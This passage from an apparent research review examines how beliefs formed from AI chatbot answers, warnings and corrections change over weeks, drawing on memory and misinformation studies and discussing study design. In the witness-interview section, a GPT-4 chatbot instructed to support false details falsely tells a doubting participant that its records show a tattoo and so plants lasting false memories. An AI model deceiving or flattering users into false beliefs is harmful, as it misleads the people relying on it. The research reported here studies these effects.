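Participants answered within the same session, so many of those who got it wrong had probably never read the note. Someone who types a question into a chatbot almost certainly knows that the answer comes from AI, so König and colleagues' result is more relevant to people who meet AI text elsewhere, such as in an article or a forwarded message. Only 17 of the 569 people who wrote a message mentioned AI in it, although about half of the participants had received no note. A friend who receives a message that doesn't mention AI learns the claim without its source, and so can't later remember where it came from.

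People might remember the source of a fact either better or worse if they learned it in a conversation with an AI. The conversation may be distinctive, especially for someone who rarely uses a chatbot, but a regular user's conversations are much alike. Zindulka and colleagues hypothesize that people who search with AI may find it harder to remember how they found something, because they no longer move from site to site and form memories along the way. They can't test this with their own results.

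### When source confusion affects belief

Source confusion changes what people believe only if they would have treated the real source differently, for example by discounting it or checking what it said. Suppose people rate a claim at 70 out of 100 if they think it comes from a textbook and at 55 if they think it comes from a chatbot. If 35% of them misremember the chatbot's claim as coming from a textbook, average belief rises by 0.35 × 15, or about 5 points. If they trust both sources equally, the confusion doesn't change average belief, and if they trust the chatbot more, it lowers it.

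In some studies, knowing that a text came from AI made little difference to how much people trusted it. König and colleagues found average trust ratings of 5.21 out of 7 with a note that the text came from AI and 5.38 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants judged AI-written dialogues about health, some of them pseudoscientific. The average credibility rating was 4.11 among those who recognised the dialogue as AI-written and 4.18 among those who attributed it to people. If readers like these later forgot where a claim came from, that should not make them believe it more, because they hadn't trusted it noticeably less for coming from AI.

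But in Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people were less persuaded when they thought they were talking to an AI. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot that had the same instructions throughout. The researchers told some participants it was an AI and others that it was a human. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale when participants thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a person. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but found few differences between them and the participants they kept.

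Ballot and colleagues note that Boissin and colleagues found no effect of the label in an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories in general. They suggest that people may be warier of AI on health questions, or may have become warier since the earlier study. Researchers therefore can't assume that people always discount what an AI says by the same amount, and need to measure the discount for the subject and the people they are studying.

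If people do discount what an AI says, forgetting that it was the source could produce a sleeper effect. *The Trajectory of Truth* describes the related idea that a repeated claim may become more believable because people forget where they first saw it and attribute it to a better source. Ballot and colleagues measured belief only right after the debate, so their results don't show whether the discount lasts.

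The experiment by Bell and colleagues shows that losing the source can also lower belief. Students first rated credible product claims, on a scale from −3 to +3, at an average of 1.37 when the label named the testing institute and 0.66 when it said "Advertisement". After about ten minutes, the averages were 0.91 and 0.64. The gap shrank by more than half because ratings of the institute's claims fell, while ratings of the advertisements' claims barely changed. Someone who learns a true claim from a chatbot or textbook they trust may likewise lose a reason to believe it if they forget where it came from.

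Even people who trust chatbots may want to check some of what chatbots tell them. A man who remembers that a chatbot told him how much of a medicine to take may look up the dose first, but he probably won't if he thinks his pharmacist told him. If a developer announces that its system gave wrong advice, users can reconsider that advice only if they remember where they got it. Zindulka and colleagues add that people who mistake AI text for their own work may treat a document as more reliable than it is.

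### Measuring source memory in a delayed test

Researchers have to ask about belief and source separately, because neither answer predicts the other well. Two people may both believe the claim about rinsing chicken, but one remembers that it came from a chatbot and the other is certain that it came from a cookbook. A researcher who asked only what they believed would treat them as the same, although only the first would connect a warning about the chatbot to the claim.

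Researchers also need to separate memory from guessing, which is hard when participants have only one source to choose. Someone invited back to a study about a chatbot can guess that any familiar claims came from the chatbot, and would score almost 100% without remembering where any of them came from.

Researchers can separate memory for a source from guessing by giving each participant claims from at least two sources, for example a chatbot conversation on one subject and a textbook passage on another. Suppose one group remembers the source of 40% of the claims and guesses "chatbot" half the time for the rest. It will correctly attribute 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, of the chatbot's claims. A second group that remembers no sources but guesses "chatbot" 70% of the time will get the same score. The groups will differ on the textbook's claims, because the first will attribute 30% of them to the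 chatbot and the second 70%.

Researchers should randomly assign claims to sources. Otherwise participants could use a claim's plausibility to infer its source, as the students did with the advertisements. The later test should also include new claims. When participants mistakenly think they have seen one before, they can only guess its source, so their answers show which source they tend to guess. Every claim in the test should be in the same plain wording, so that participants can't identify a chatbot's claims by their style.

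These estimates require many answers. Bell and colleagues tested each student on 160 claims, and Zindulka and colleagues tested each participant on 60 sentences. An ordinary conversation may produce only five or ten claims worth asking about, which is too few to estimate one person's source memory. Researchers can estimate a group average by combining participants' answers, but they would still need to allow for differences between people and between claims. Some claims are easier to trace than others, and the model in *The AI Memory Gap* fitted poorly partly because it did not account for these differences.

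## What delay does to false claims and to corrections

A false claim usually loses influence in the weeks after someone hears it, but sometimes its influence lasts or grows. Corrections lose influence too, and the old belief may then return. Psychologists studied these changes for decades before chatbots existed, using films, trivia statements and news headlines. Their results suggest what a delayed belief test of an AI system is likely to show.

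### Misleading details about a past event

In the misinformation effect, people who receive false details about an event later remember those details as part of it. In the usual experiment, which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus developed in the 1970s, participants see an event, receive misleading information about it, and then take a memory test. *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory* (Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout, 2013) describes an early version by Loftus, Miller and Burns. Participants saw pictures of a traffic accident, including one of a red Datsun at either a stop sign or a yield sign. The researchers then asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was at the yield sign. In the memory test, 71% of the people who had seen a yield sign chose the right picture, compared with 41% of those who had seen a stop sign. The question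 mentioned the sign only in passing, so participants had little reason to check it against their memory.

A chatbot could mislead people in the same way about something they have seen or read, such as a meeting or a film. The effect doesn't apply to the claim about rinsing chicken, because the woman who asked about roasting a chicken has no memory of an event for the claim to distort.

A delay can come before or after the misleading information. Sievwright, Philipp and colleagues (2021), in *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, note that waiting at least a day before misleading people makes the effect larger, because their memory of the event has faded by then. In their own experiment, 99 people watched a film of a fictional school shooting, and 5 to 10 days later about half of them read an account with eight false details. The misled group was worse at telling true statements from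 false ones (*d* = 0.59). But participants read the account and took the test in the same session, so the result doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

The delay after the misleading information is the one that matters for a delayed belief test, and the evidence on its effect conflicts. *The detrimental effects of delay on the endorsement of misleading details* (Shah and Knott, 2023) reports that several studies found that the misinformation effect grows with time. Frost, Ingraham and Wilson (2002) explained this growth by source monitoring. Soon after the experiment, a participant may remember that a detail came from the questionnaire and reject it. Weeks later, the participant may remember the detail but not where it came from, and mistake it for part of the event. Zhu and colleagues found that some participants still showed the effect after about a year and a half.

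Shah and Knott found the opposite in an experiment with 46 people. Participants looked at photographs of an assault, a cemetery and a restaurant, then answered questions that contained false details, such as a large pigeon on a hedge. Ten minutes later, they accepted 53% of the prominent false details that the questions had suggested and 13% of similar details that the questions had not suggested. A group tested after a week accepted 33% and 28%. The effect therefore fell from 40 points to 5, a persistence ratio of about 12%, because participants tested after a week accepted fewer of the suggested details and more of the others.

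Shah and Knott suggest that a recent false detail comes to mind more easily than the original one, and that it loses this advantage within a week. For smaller details, such as the colour of a woman's top, the effect also disappeared for the photographs of the cemetery and the restaurant, but not for the one of the assault. They think it lasted there because people store emotional events, and what they later hear about them, more firmly. That explanation is tentative, since the difference between the photographs narrowly missed statistical significance and each participant answered only one question of each kind per test. The comparison for prominent details used two different groups, of 22 and 24 people.

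An earlier experiment by Porter and colleagues, which Shah and Knott hoped to replicate, followed people for longer. Between one week and one month, misled participants lost more accuracy than participants who had not been misled. The effect probably shrinks if people forget the false detail before they forget the event, and grows if they forget the event or the source first.

Lommen and colleagues tested the effect outside the laboratory, with Dutch soldiers who had served in Afghanistan. About two months after the soldiers came home, an interviewer described a fictitious, harmless missile attack on their base on New Year's Eve, including the sound of the explosion, and asked whether they had experienced it. Of the 213 soldiers who said no, 55 (26%) reported on a questionnaire seven months later that they had.

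The study had no comparison group of soldiers who hadn't heard about the attack. Soldiers also reported more of the other events on the questionnaire as time passed, with increases averaging 10%, so some would probably have ticked the attack anyway. Some may also have misread the question, as it was a single item on a list. Even so, the soldiers had all denied experiencing the attack on the day they heard of it, so a test given only then would have found no effect.

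### Repetition and perceived truth

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. It occurs for both true and false statements. The most common explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Ease of processing and familiarity should both fade with time, so if either explains the effect, it should shrink. The rival explanation is that people forget a claim's source and attribute it to a more credible one, in which case the effect should grow.

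*The Trajectory of Truth* tested these predictions in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect data. It had 608 participants, and the researchers analysed data from 567 of them. Participants first sorted 64 obscure statements by topic, without judging whether they were true. One true statement was that the area between the eyebrows is called the glabella. Participants then rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true) in four tests over the next month. Each test had 16 statements from the sorting task and 16 new ones, and no statement appeared in more than one test.

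| Time since first reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

After a month, about 21% of the immediate effect remained. Most of the decline came in the first day, so testing people only at one week and one month would have missed it. The results fit the explanations based on ease and familiarity and count against the idea that forgetting the source makes repeated statements more believable. People may still forget the source, but any gain in belief from this was smaller than the loss from fading familiarity.

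*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimated an average effect of 0.37 in Hedges' *g*, a standardised effect size similar to *d*, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The estimate was 0.46 when participants were tested immediately, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 after up to a week and 0.25 after longer delays.

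These figures don't show a steady decline. After Ye and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies, the only reliable difference between delays was a smaller effect later the same day than within the week. But most of these comparisons are between studies that used different people, statements and tasks. *The Trajectory of Truth* tested the same people with the same kind of statements at every delay, so it is better evidence about the effect of delay, although it is only one experiment.

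How people first read a claim seems to matter more than the delay. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect was 0.10 when participants had judged the truth of each statement on first reading, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. Earlier research suggests that this protection wears off after about two days. The effect was also smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41).

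When participants received a sign that repeated statements were false, the effect reversed, and they later rated those statements as less true than new ones (−0.18). Telling people afterwards which statements were false had a strong effect (−1.12, from seven results), while simple labels had no reliable effect (0.04, from five). These figures combine different delays, so they don't show how long the effect of such a sign lasts.

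The illusory truth effect also influences delayed belief tests, because the researcher's question repeats the claim. If the woman sees the claim about rinsing chicken on a questionnaire three weeks after reading it in a chatbot's reply, it may look a little truer to her than a new claim would, even if the reply never persuaded her. But a boost of 0.14 on a seven-point scale is small, so if a trial finds a large difference between discussed and new claims after a month, one earlier reading is unlikely to explain all of it.

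### The sleeper effect

A sleeper effect occurs when people at first discount a message because of its source or a warning, but the message later gains influence. Carl Hovland and colleagues noticed it during the Second World War, when they showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days.

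Hovland and colleagues first thought the soldiers had forgotten that the film was propaganda. But in later experiments, participants could still name an untrustworthy source at the delayed test. Hovland's group then proposed that people remember both the message and the source, but no longer connect them when the subject comes up. In the 1980s, Pratkanis and colleagues ran 17 experiments and proposed a simpler explanation, which was that the warning's effect fades faster than the message's.

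Their explanation can be written as a subtraction. If *M*(*t*) is the effect the message would have had alone at time *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the amount by which the warning reduces it, the remaining effect is:

*E*(*t*) = *M*(*t*) − *C*(*t*)

A sleeper effect occurs if *C* falls by more points than *M* between the two tests. Imagine a false claim that would raise belief by 20 points without a warning, and a warning that takes away 16 of them. Every four weeks, the effect of the claim halves and the effect of the warning falls by three quarters:

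| Time | Claim alone | Reduction from the warning | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Four weeks | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Eight weeks | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The remaining effect rises by half over the first four weeks, giving a persistence ratio of 150%, and then falls. The claim itself loses influence the whole time. A researcher who tested people only right after the conversation and at eight weeks would conclude that nothing had changed. Even when the effect peaks, the warned claim has less influence than it would have had without a warning.

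Many researchers failed to reproduce the sleeper effect, and by the 1970s some suggested giving up on it. Cook and colleagues replied that the failed studies had not met the necessary conditions. The message has to be persuasive, the warning has to suppress most of the message's effect at first, and the second test has to come after the warning has faded but while the message still has some effect. Experiments that met these conditions did find a sleeper effect. The conditions make sense given the subtraction, but they also make the theory hard to disprove, since a researcher can blame a failure on an unmet condition.

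A 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín found that persuasion rose over time when both the arguments and the warning had a strong effect at first. The rise was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when the warning came after it. When the warning came first, there was no significant sleeper effect, perhaps because people read the message more sceptically from the start.

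In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) tested whether an early warning would also protect people from invented news. Participants rated the accuracy of 15 political and general headlines, three of which the researchers had made up. Some participants had to click through a warning before reading each false headline, some saw a warning underneath it, and some learned it was false only after rating it. Two weeks later, 418 people rated the headlines again without warnings.

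The early warning worked well at first. Among participants with a party preference, it lowered belief in false headlines by about 1.3 points on a five-point scale when the headlines suited their politics and by about 0.7 points when they went against them, compared with people who had not yet received a warning. Two weeks later, people who had received the early warning believed the headlines about as much as those who had received the correction afterwards, and slightly less, by 0.29 points, than those who had seen the warning underneath. When participants finally sorted all the headlines into true and false, they called an average of 1.36 of the three false ones true.

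Participants' belief in headlines they once knew to be false fits a sleeper effect. But every participant received some kind of warning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the warnings lowered belief. Belief may also have risen because the headlines were familiar the second time. One in five participants said they had come across at least one of the invented stories outside the survey, which was impossible, and their belief rose more than other people's. This source confusion made it seem to them that a second source had confirmed the stories.

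A chatbot's "I'm not certain about this" is much weaker than a warning that a headline is entirely made up. If the chatbot's caveat barely lowers belief at first, a sleeper effect can restore little belief later. The risk of such a rebound is greatest when a persuasive answer comes with a warning strong enough to make the user reject it at the time.

### How corrected beliefs drift back

People often keep relying on a false claim after learning that it is wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) used an invented news report about a footballer whose club leaves him out of an important match. The report first gives a failed drug test as the reason, but the club's chairman later denies this. A reader who accepts the denial no longer has an explanation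 for the player's absence, and may therefore keep relying on the drug test.

Another explanation is that a familiar claim comes to mind automatically, while remembering its correction takes effort. If the memory of the correction fades first, belief in the claim will rise again, which is called belief regression. This resembles a sleeper effect, with the correction acting as the warning, except that the person believed the claim before it was corrected.

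Swire and colleagues asked people to rate their belief in myths and facts, corrected the myths, and then measured belief again. The corrections held up better over shorter delays and among younger participants, as the memory explanation predicts. In a later study by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, people who remembered fewer of the corrections after a month had returned further towards their original beliefs.

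*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) examined which kind of correction lasts longest. Participants read 48 headlines, half of them false, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 4. They then saw corrections of most of the false headlines and rated all the headlines again. One group of 351 people returned after a week, and another of 369 after a month.

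The researchers compared three ways of correcting a false headline such as "Virginia is the No. 1 recipient of federal dollars". One repeated the headline with a label saying it was false, another gave only the true version, which named California, and the third showed the false headline and then the true one. Immediately afterwards, the two corrections that repeated the false headline reduced belief in it most. After a week and after a month, belief was lowest with the correction that showed both versions. After a month, the label had lost so much of its effect that it worked no better than the true version alone.

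Belief in the false headlines rose again after every kind of correction, but it stayed below belief in false headlines that researchers hadn't corrected. The corrections therefore had some lasting benefit. The advantage of showing both versions is less certain, because participants spent 16 seconds on those corrections and only 8 on the others. Wahlheim and colleagues chose the shorter time for the others because people in a pilot got bored looking at a single headline for 16 seconds.

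The participants also rated how sure they were that each headline had been corrected. When they were certain both right after the correction and a month later, their belief in the headline stayed well below its original level. When they were certain only right after the correction, their belief was back to about its original level a month later, whichever correction they had seen.

This is strong evidence that memory and belief are correlated, but it doesn't prove that forgetting caused the regression. Someone who never accepted a correction may have paid less attention to it, or may have decided a month later that such a plausible headline can't have been corrected. The researchers did not ask whether participants accepted the corrections.

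Belief in true information also faded. When Wahlheim and colleagues confirmed that a headline was true, belief in it rose by more than one standard deviation, then fell by at least 0.38 standard deviations. The fall was larger after a month than after a week. A user who learns a correct fact from a chatbot can therefore lose confidence in it without seeing any argument against it.

Some psychologists have worried that corrections could do harm by repeating false claims, especially to people who had never heard them. This matters for chatbots, which often mention common myths that the user didn't ask about. Prike and colleagues tested for this harm in three experiments with 1,156 people in total. Reading a correction of an unfamiliar claim did not make people rely on that claim more, either immediately or after a week, although results were mixed in the third experiment, which used stories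 chosen to make participants doubt the correction.

Wahlheim and colleagues found that average belief in the corrected headlines was lower after a month than before the correction. Belief in some headlines ended up above its original level when people failed to recognise that the headlines had been corrected. But these answers are a selected group, and many may come from people who found the headline convincing for other reasons. Developers therefore have little reason to stop a chatbot from repeating a myth when correcting it, as long as the correction is clear and gives the true answer.

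### The chatbot that interviewed witnesses

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, which Loftus co-wrote, applied the misinformation experiment to a chatbot. The 200 participants watched a silent security video of an armed robbery, played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes and were then randomly split into four groups of 50.

One group had no interview. Another filled in a written survey of 25 questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question asked about a security camera near where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The remaining two groups answered the same questions from what they thought was a police chatbot. One chatbot moved on to the next question after each answer. The other used GPT-4 to respond to each answer, with instructions to support the false details. When a participant doubted that any robber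 had a tattoo, it replied that the answer did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing one.

All the participants then answered questions about the video, including one for each false detail, and 194 of them answered the same questions again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that they accepted:

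| Group | Same session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Participants who talked with the GPT-4 chatbot accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4% of them. The paper sometimes describes this figure as the share of users who were misled, but the share who accepted any false details must have been at least 36.4% and could have been much higher.

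The GPT-4 group's false memories remained constant over the week, as the researchers conclude, but the effect of the interview shrank because false memories increased in the other groups. The gap between the GPT-4 group and the group with no interview fell from 25.6 points to 16.4, a persistence ratio of 64%. Its gap with the written survey group, which answered the same misleading questions without any AI, fell by about half, from 14.8 points to 7.6.

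The group without an interview may have made more errors after a week because they remembered less of the video. The first memory test may also have misled them. It included a direct question about whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, and a week later some may have remembered the tattoo but not where the idea came from. Such effects can make a comparison group less useful in a delayed test.

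Confidence followed a similar pattern. The researchers scored each false memory from 1 to 3 according to how sure the participant was. In the same session, the GPT-4 group averaged 1.02 and the group without an interview averaged 0.48. A week later, the averages were 1.12 and 0.68. The GPT-4 group's score after a week was also higher than the scripted chatbot group's score of 0.79, although the two groups had not differed reliably at first.

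These scores reflect both how often people formed false memories and how confident they were in them. An accepted false detail scored at least 1, so an average below 1 must include zeros for details or people without a false memory. The group without an interview therefore scored low partly because it had fewer false memories. Confidence in true details was almost the same in all four groups at both tests.

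The experiment shows that a chatbot designed to reinforce errors can cause false memories that last at least a week. An ordinary assistant has no instructions to defend false details, so the experiment doesn't show how often one would do this by accident. It still shows that agreeing with users can be harmful, because in many of the exchanges the chatbot only had to confirm and elaborate on a mistake the participant had already made in answering a leading question.

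The researchers called for follow-ups longer than a week and for tests of explicit warnings. Some later chatbot experiments also brought people back after a delay, but Zindulka and colleagues tested source memory, and *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* measured belief in common misconceptions. Neither study used witnesses to an event, so neither can show how long false memories from a chatbot interview last.

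### Predictions for AI answers

Only the witness study used a conversation with an AI, so applying the other results to chatbots involves some guesswork. A conversation may leave stronger memories than a headline shown for eight seconds, and people may discount a chatbot more or less than they discount a newspaper. The predictions about repetition and corrections have the best evidence, from large experiments that tested people up to a month later. The evidence on misleading details conflicts, and the sleeper effect depends on conditions that many chatbot answers won't meet.

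| Effect | False AI answer without a warning | False AI answer with a warning | AI correction of a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation effect | Can distort the memory of an event the user saw; may fade within a week or last for months | A warning before the answer should help, but less once the user forgets the source | No clear prediction |
| Repetition | The claim seems slightly truer when the user meets it again; the boost shrinks over a month | A clear statement that the claim is false can cancel or reverse the boost; a simple label may not | Repeating the myth makes it more familiar, but the correction usually outweighs this |
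| Sleeper effect | None, because the user had no reason to discount the answer | Belief may rise for a time if the warning was strong at first and fades faster than the claim | The correction may gain influence if the user at first discounted it for coming from an AI |
| Belief regression | No correction to forget, but the new belief may still weaken | Belief may return towards its earlier level as the user forgets the warning | Part of the improvement disappears, mostly where the user forgets the correction |

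## Choosing the comparison, the delay and the setting

Researchers who want to know what people believe weeks after talking to an AI have to decide what the comparison group will do, how long to wait before asking again, and whether participants will have an assigned conversation or use the AI as they normally would. Two teams that make different choices can get different results for the same chatbot even if neither makes a mistake.

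### What the comparison group does

A study without a comparison group can show that people changed, but not why. Trattner describes a study of doctors who looked for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. They found growths in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before an AI tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The doctors may have lost some of their skill, but the patients or the workload could also have changed.

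Researchers can choose from several kinds of comparison group:

| Comparison group | What the difference between the groups estimates | What researchers need to match |
|---|---|---|
| No activity | The effect of the whole session, including time spent thinking about the subject | The survey questions and their timing |
| Chat with an AI about something else | The effect of discussing this subject, apart from the effect of chatting with an AI | The AI model and the length of the chat |
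| Web search | The advantage of asking a chatbot over looking the subject up | The question participants try to answer and the time they have |
| Textbook passage | The advantage of conversation over reading | The facts covered and the time |
| Unaided practice | Whether people learn more by using the AI or by doing the task themselves | The claims, evidence, time, feedback and chances to judge |

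The right comparison depends on what someone wants to claim. If a developer advertises a chatbot as a better way to learn about food safety than a cookbook, researchers should compare it with a cookbook. If a health agency wants to know what the chatbot does to people who would otherwise have read nothing, a group given no activity is more useful. A neutral chat is useful when researchers suspect that talking with any AI affects people's answers, for example by putting them in a good mood.

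How closely to match the content also depends on the claim. To find out whether conversation works better than reading, researchers need to give both groups the same facts. Otherwise the chatbot may do better only because it mentioned more of the answers. But to find out whether people are better off asking a chatbot or opening a book, researchers should leave both sources as they are, since the chatbot's choice of facts is part of its effect. If they match the facts, they may find no difference even though the chatbot normally leaves out a warning that the book includes.

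Researchers also have to decide whether to fix the time each group spends. A chatbot may give someone in two minutes what takes ten minutes to find by searching. Making both groups spend ten minutes removes the chatbot's advantage in speed, but if people can stop when they like, a difference in belief may only reflect how long each group spent on the subject. Reporting the time alongside the beliefs at least lets readers judge whether it is likely to explain the difference.

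Researchers easily overlook differences in how often each group has to judge the claims. Someone in a conversation may have to state an opinion, defend it and hear a reply, while someone with a textbook passage just reads. Judging a claim can change what people later believe about it, as Ye and colleagues found for repeated statements. A fair test of conversation against reading would therefore ask the readers for their opinions at matching points in the text.

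### Search results that contain AI

Web search used to be an obvious AI-free comparison, but Google now adds AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to many of its results pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that these summaries reach more than 2 billion users, who may not realise that AI wrote them. It also found that nearly 30% of the websites the summaries cited were not in the ordinary first-page results.

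*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. Some of the gap may come from the kinds of questions that trigger a summary. But if many participants in a "search" group read only the summary, a study meant to compare AI with search ends up comparing one AI answer with another.

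Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) found that AI summaries in search results also influenced people's attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users’ attitudes*, they showed 2,004 people mock results pages with or without an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms of the subject.

Researchers who want to compare a chatbot with search as people use it today can leave the AI summaries in the search results. Those who want a comparison without AI have to remove them, as Agarwal and Sen (2026) did with a browser extension that hides AI Overviews. In either case, a record of the pages each participant saw would show how much AI text the search group read.

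### Trattner's protocol for new claims

Trattner's protocol for AI fact-checking tools uses two comparison groups, because each shows something different. Participants first judge some true and false claims without AI, and researchers then randomly assign them to one of four conditions:

- **Answer-first AI.** The tool gives its verdict and explanation before the participant makes a judgement.
- **Evidence-first AI.** The tool shows evidence and asks for a judgement before it reveals the same verdict and explanation.
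- **Active practice.** Participants check similar claims without AI, using the same other resources.
- **No additional practice.** Participants spend the same amount of time on something unrelated.

Right after practising, participants in the two AI conditions judge new claims, some with the tool and some without it. One or two weeks later, everyone judges more new claims without AI. Researchers can allow web search or prepared evidence in the later test, as long as all the groups have the same resources.

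The Epistemic Transfer Effect, or ETE, is the difference in later accuracy between people who practised with the AI and people in a comparison group. If *Y* is 1 for a correct judgement in the delayed test and 0 for an incorrect one, *c* is the kind of AI practice and *k* is the comparison activity, then:

ETE(*c*, *k*) = average *Y* after *c* − average *Y* after *k*

The Tool-Removal Cost, or TRC, is the difference the tool makes while people have it. If *Z* is the same kind of score in the test right after practice, then:

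TRC(*c*) = average *Z* with the AI − average *Z* without the AI

A large TRC can mean either that people do badly alone or that the tool is very good, so the TRC doesn't measure lost skill, despite its name.

In Trattner's hypothetical example, people who practised with the AI judge 70% of the claims correctly in the delayed test, as do people who had active practice. People who had no additional practice judge 60% correctly, and the TRC is 20 points. The ETE is then 70 − 70 = 0 points compared with active practice and 70 − 60 = 10 points compared with no additional practice. A company could truthfully say that its tool improved people's judgement by 10 points, even though they would have learned just as much from active practice without it. Trattner calls the result against active practice "verification on loan", because the tool helps while people have it but leaves them no better at judging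 claims than active practice would.

A measured difference of 0 doesn't prove that two groups are equal, since a small study can easily miss a real difference. Trattner therefore asks researchers to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, such as one within 5 points either way. They can then call the groups equivalent only if the whole range of plausible values for the difference lies within those limits.

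Trattner also describes a study that shows how hard the protocol is to carry out. It assigned 552 adults in the United States to answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or practice with sources. Of these, 474 returned after a median of eight days and judged 16 new claims. The evidence-first group's odds of a correct judgement were about 21% lower than the answer-first group's, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The study had no group without additional practice, so it can't show whether any of the three groups learned anything.

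Its immediate test was also flawed because participants always had the AI for the first four claims and never for the last four. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the answer-first group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the evidence-first group, but some of that drop may have been due to tiredness. Randomly choosing which claims came with AI would have separated the effect of tiredness from the effect of losing the AI.

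The delayed effect on retained belief is the same kind of subtraction as the ETE, but it uses beliefs about discussed claims instead of accuracy on new ones. Researchers can therefore use Trattner's two comparison groups to measure it, but the active practice group has to encounter the same claims.

### How long to wait

A test a few minutes after a conversation measures what people understood and accepted. A test after a week measures what remains after the fastest forgetting, and it suits beliefs that people will soon act on, such as how to handle raw chicken. After a month, many people no longer remember a correction or a warning, so a test can show whether their beliefs depended on it. After several months, a test can show whether a conversation changed someone's lasting views, but by then the person has had many other chances to change their mind.

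The best guide to choosing the delay is when the belief will matter. If a chatbot answers questions about a vaccine that people will be offered in three weeks, a test after three weeks is more useful than one after three days or six months. Trattner notes that a one-week test can't establish that an effect lasts for months.

Effects can shrink a great deal within a week. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, a study of a programme against misinformation, cites earlier work in which the effect of one such programme fell from 0.95 to 0.28 standard deviations in that time, a persistence ratio of 29%.

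Researchers can't safely predict a later effect from an earlier one. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested "inoculation", which warns people about misleading arguments and shows how they work. In one experiment, participants read an inoculation message about climate change. Either straight away or after a delay, they saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about its causes, then estimated what share of climate scientists think humans are causing it. The message's effect was 0.74 standard deviations straight away, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days.

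The effect roughly halved in the first eight days. If it had kept halving at that rate, it would have been about 0.07 after 29 days, a quarter of what the researchers found. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a steady rate, but *The Trajectory of Truth* also found a decline that started fast and then slowed for repeated statements. Tests after a day, a week and a month therefore reveal more about the decline than three tests spaced ten days apart. A middle test is also the only way to catch a sleeper effect that rises and then fades.

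Participants rarely return on exactly the planned day. Maertens and colleagues excluded people who came back more than three days early or late and reported the actual median delays. Without such a limit, a "one-month" result can mix people who returned after three weeks with people who returned after six.

### How an earlier test changes a later one

Answering questions about something strengthens people's memory of it, so a survey right after a conversation can make the conversation's effect last longer. Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, showed people a short video about misleading posts. Some rated posts right after the video and again 48 hours later, while others rated them only after 48 hours. At 48 hours, those who had taken the first test were still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy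 posts from neutral ones (*d* = 0.42), but those who had not taken it were no better (*d* = 0.01). A second experiment, which used a game instead of a video, had similar results and suggested that the first test worked by strengthening people's memory of the lesson.

The difference may also matter over months. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), people played a game that teaches them about misleading techniques. In one experiment, which tested participants at regular intervals, the game's effect remained stable for at least three months. In another, without regular tests, it was no longer statistically significant after two months. Comparing separate experiments with fewer than 200 people each gives weaker evidence than a study that randomly assigns people to take the early test.

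A comparison group doesn't remove this problem, because both groups take the early survey but only the AI group has a conversation to remember. In a later experiment with the same game, Maertens and colleagues tested each inoculated participant only once after the game. They tested the control group three times, because earlier studies had found that repeated tests had little effect on people who had not played.

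Suppose the first survey accounts for 2 points of the 5-point delayed effect in the chicken study, where the immediate effect was 12 points. The study would report a persistence ratio of 42%, but among ordinary users, who don't take a survey after every chat, it would be 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. A survey question about rinsing chicken might instead make the woman suspicious enough to look it up, and then the study would underestimate how long the false belief lasts.

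The two-month result in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* reflects the combined effect of the session and the two surveys participants had answered since. The comparison between groups that took the same surveys is still fair, but the result may overstate how much of the effect would remain without those surveys.

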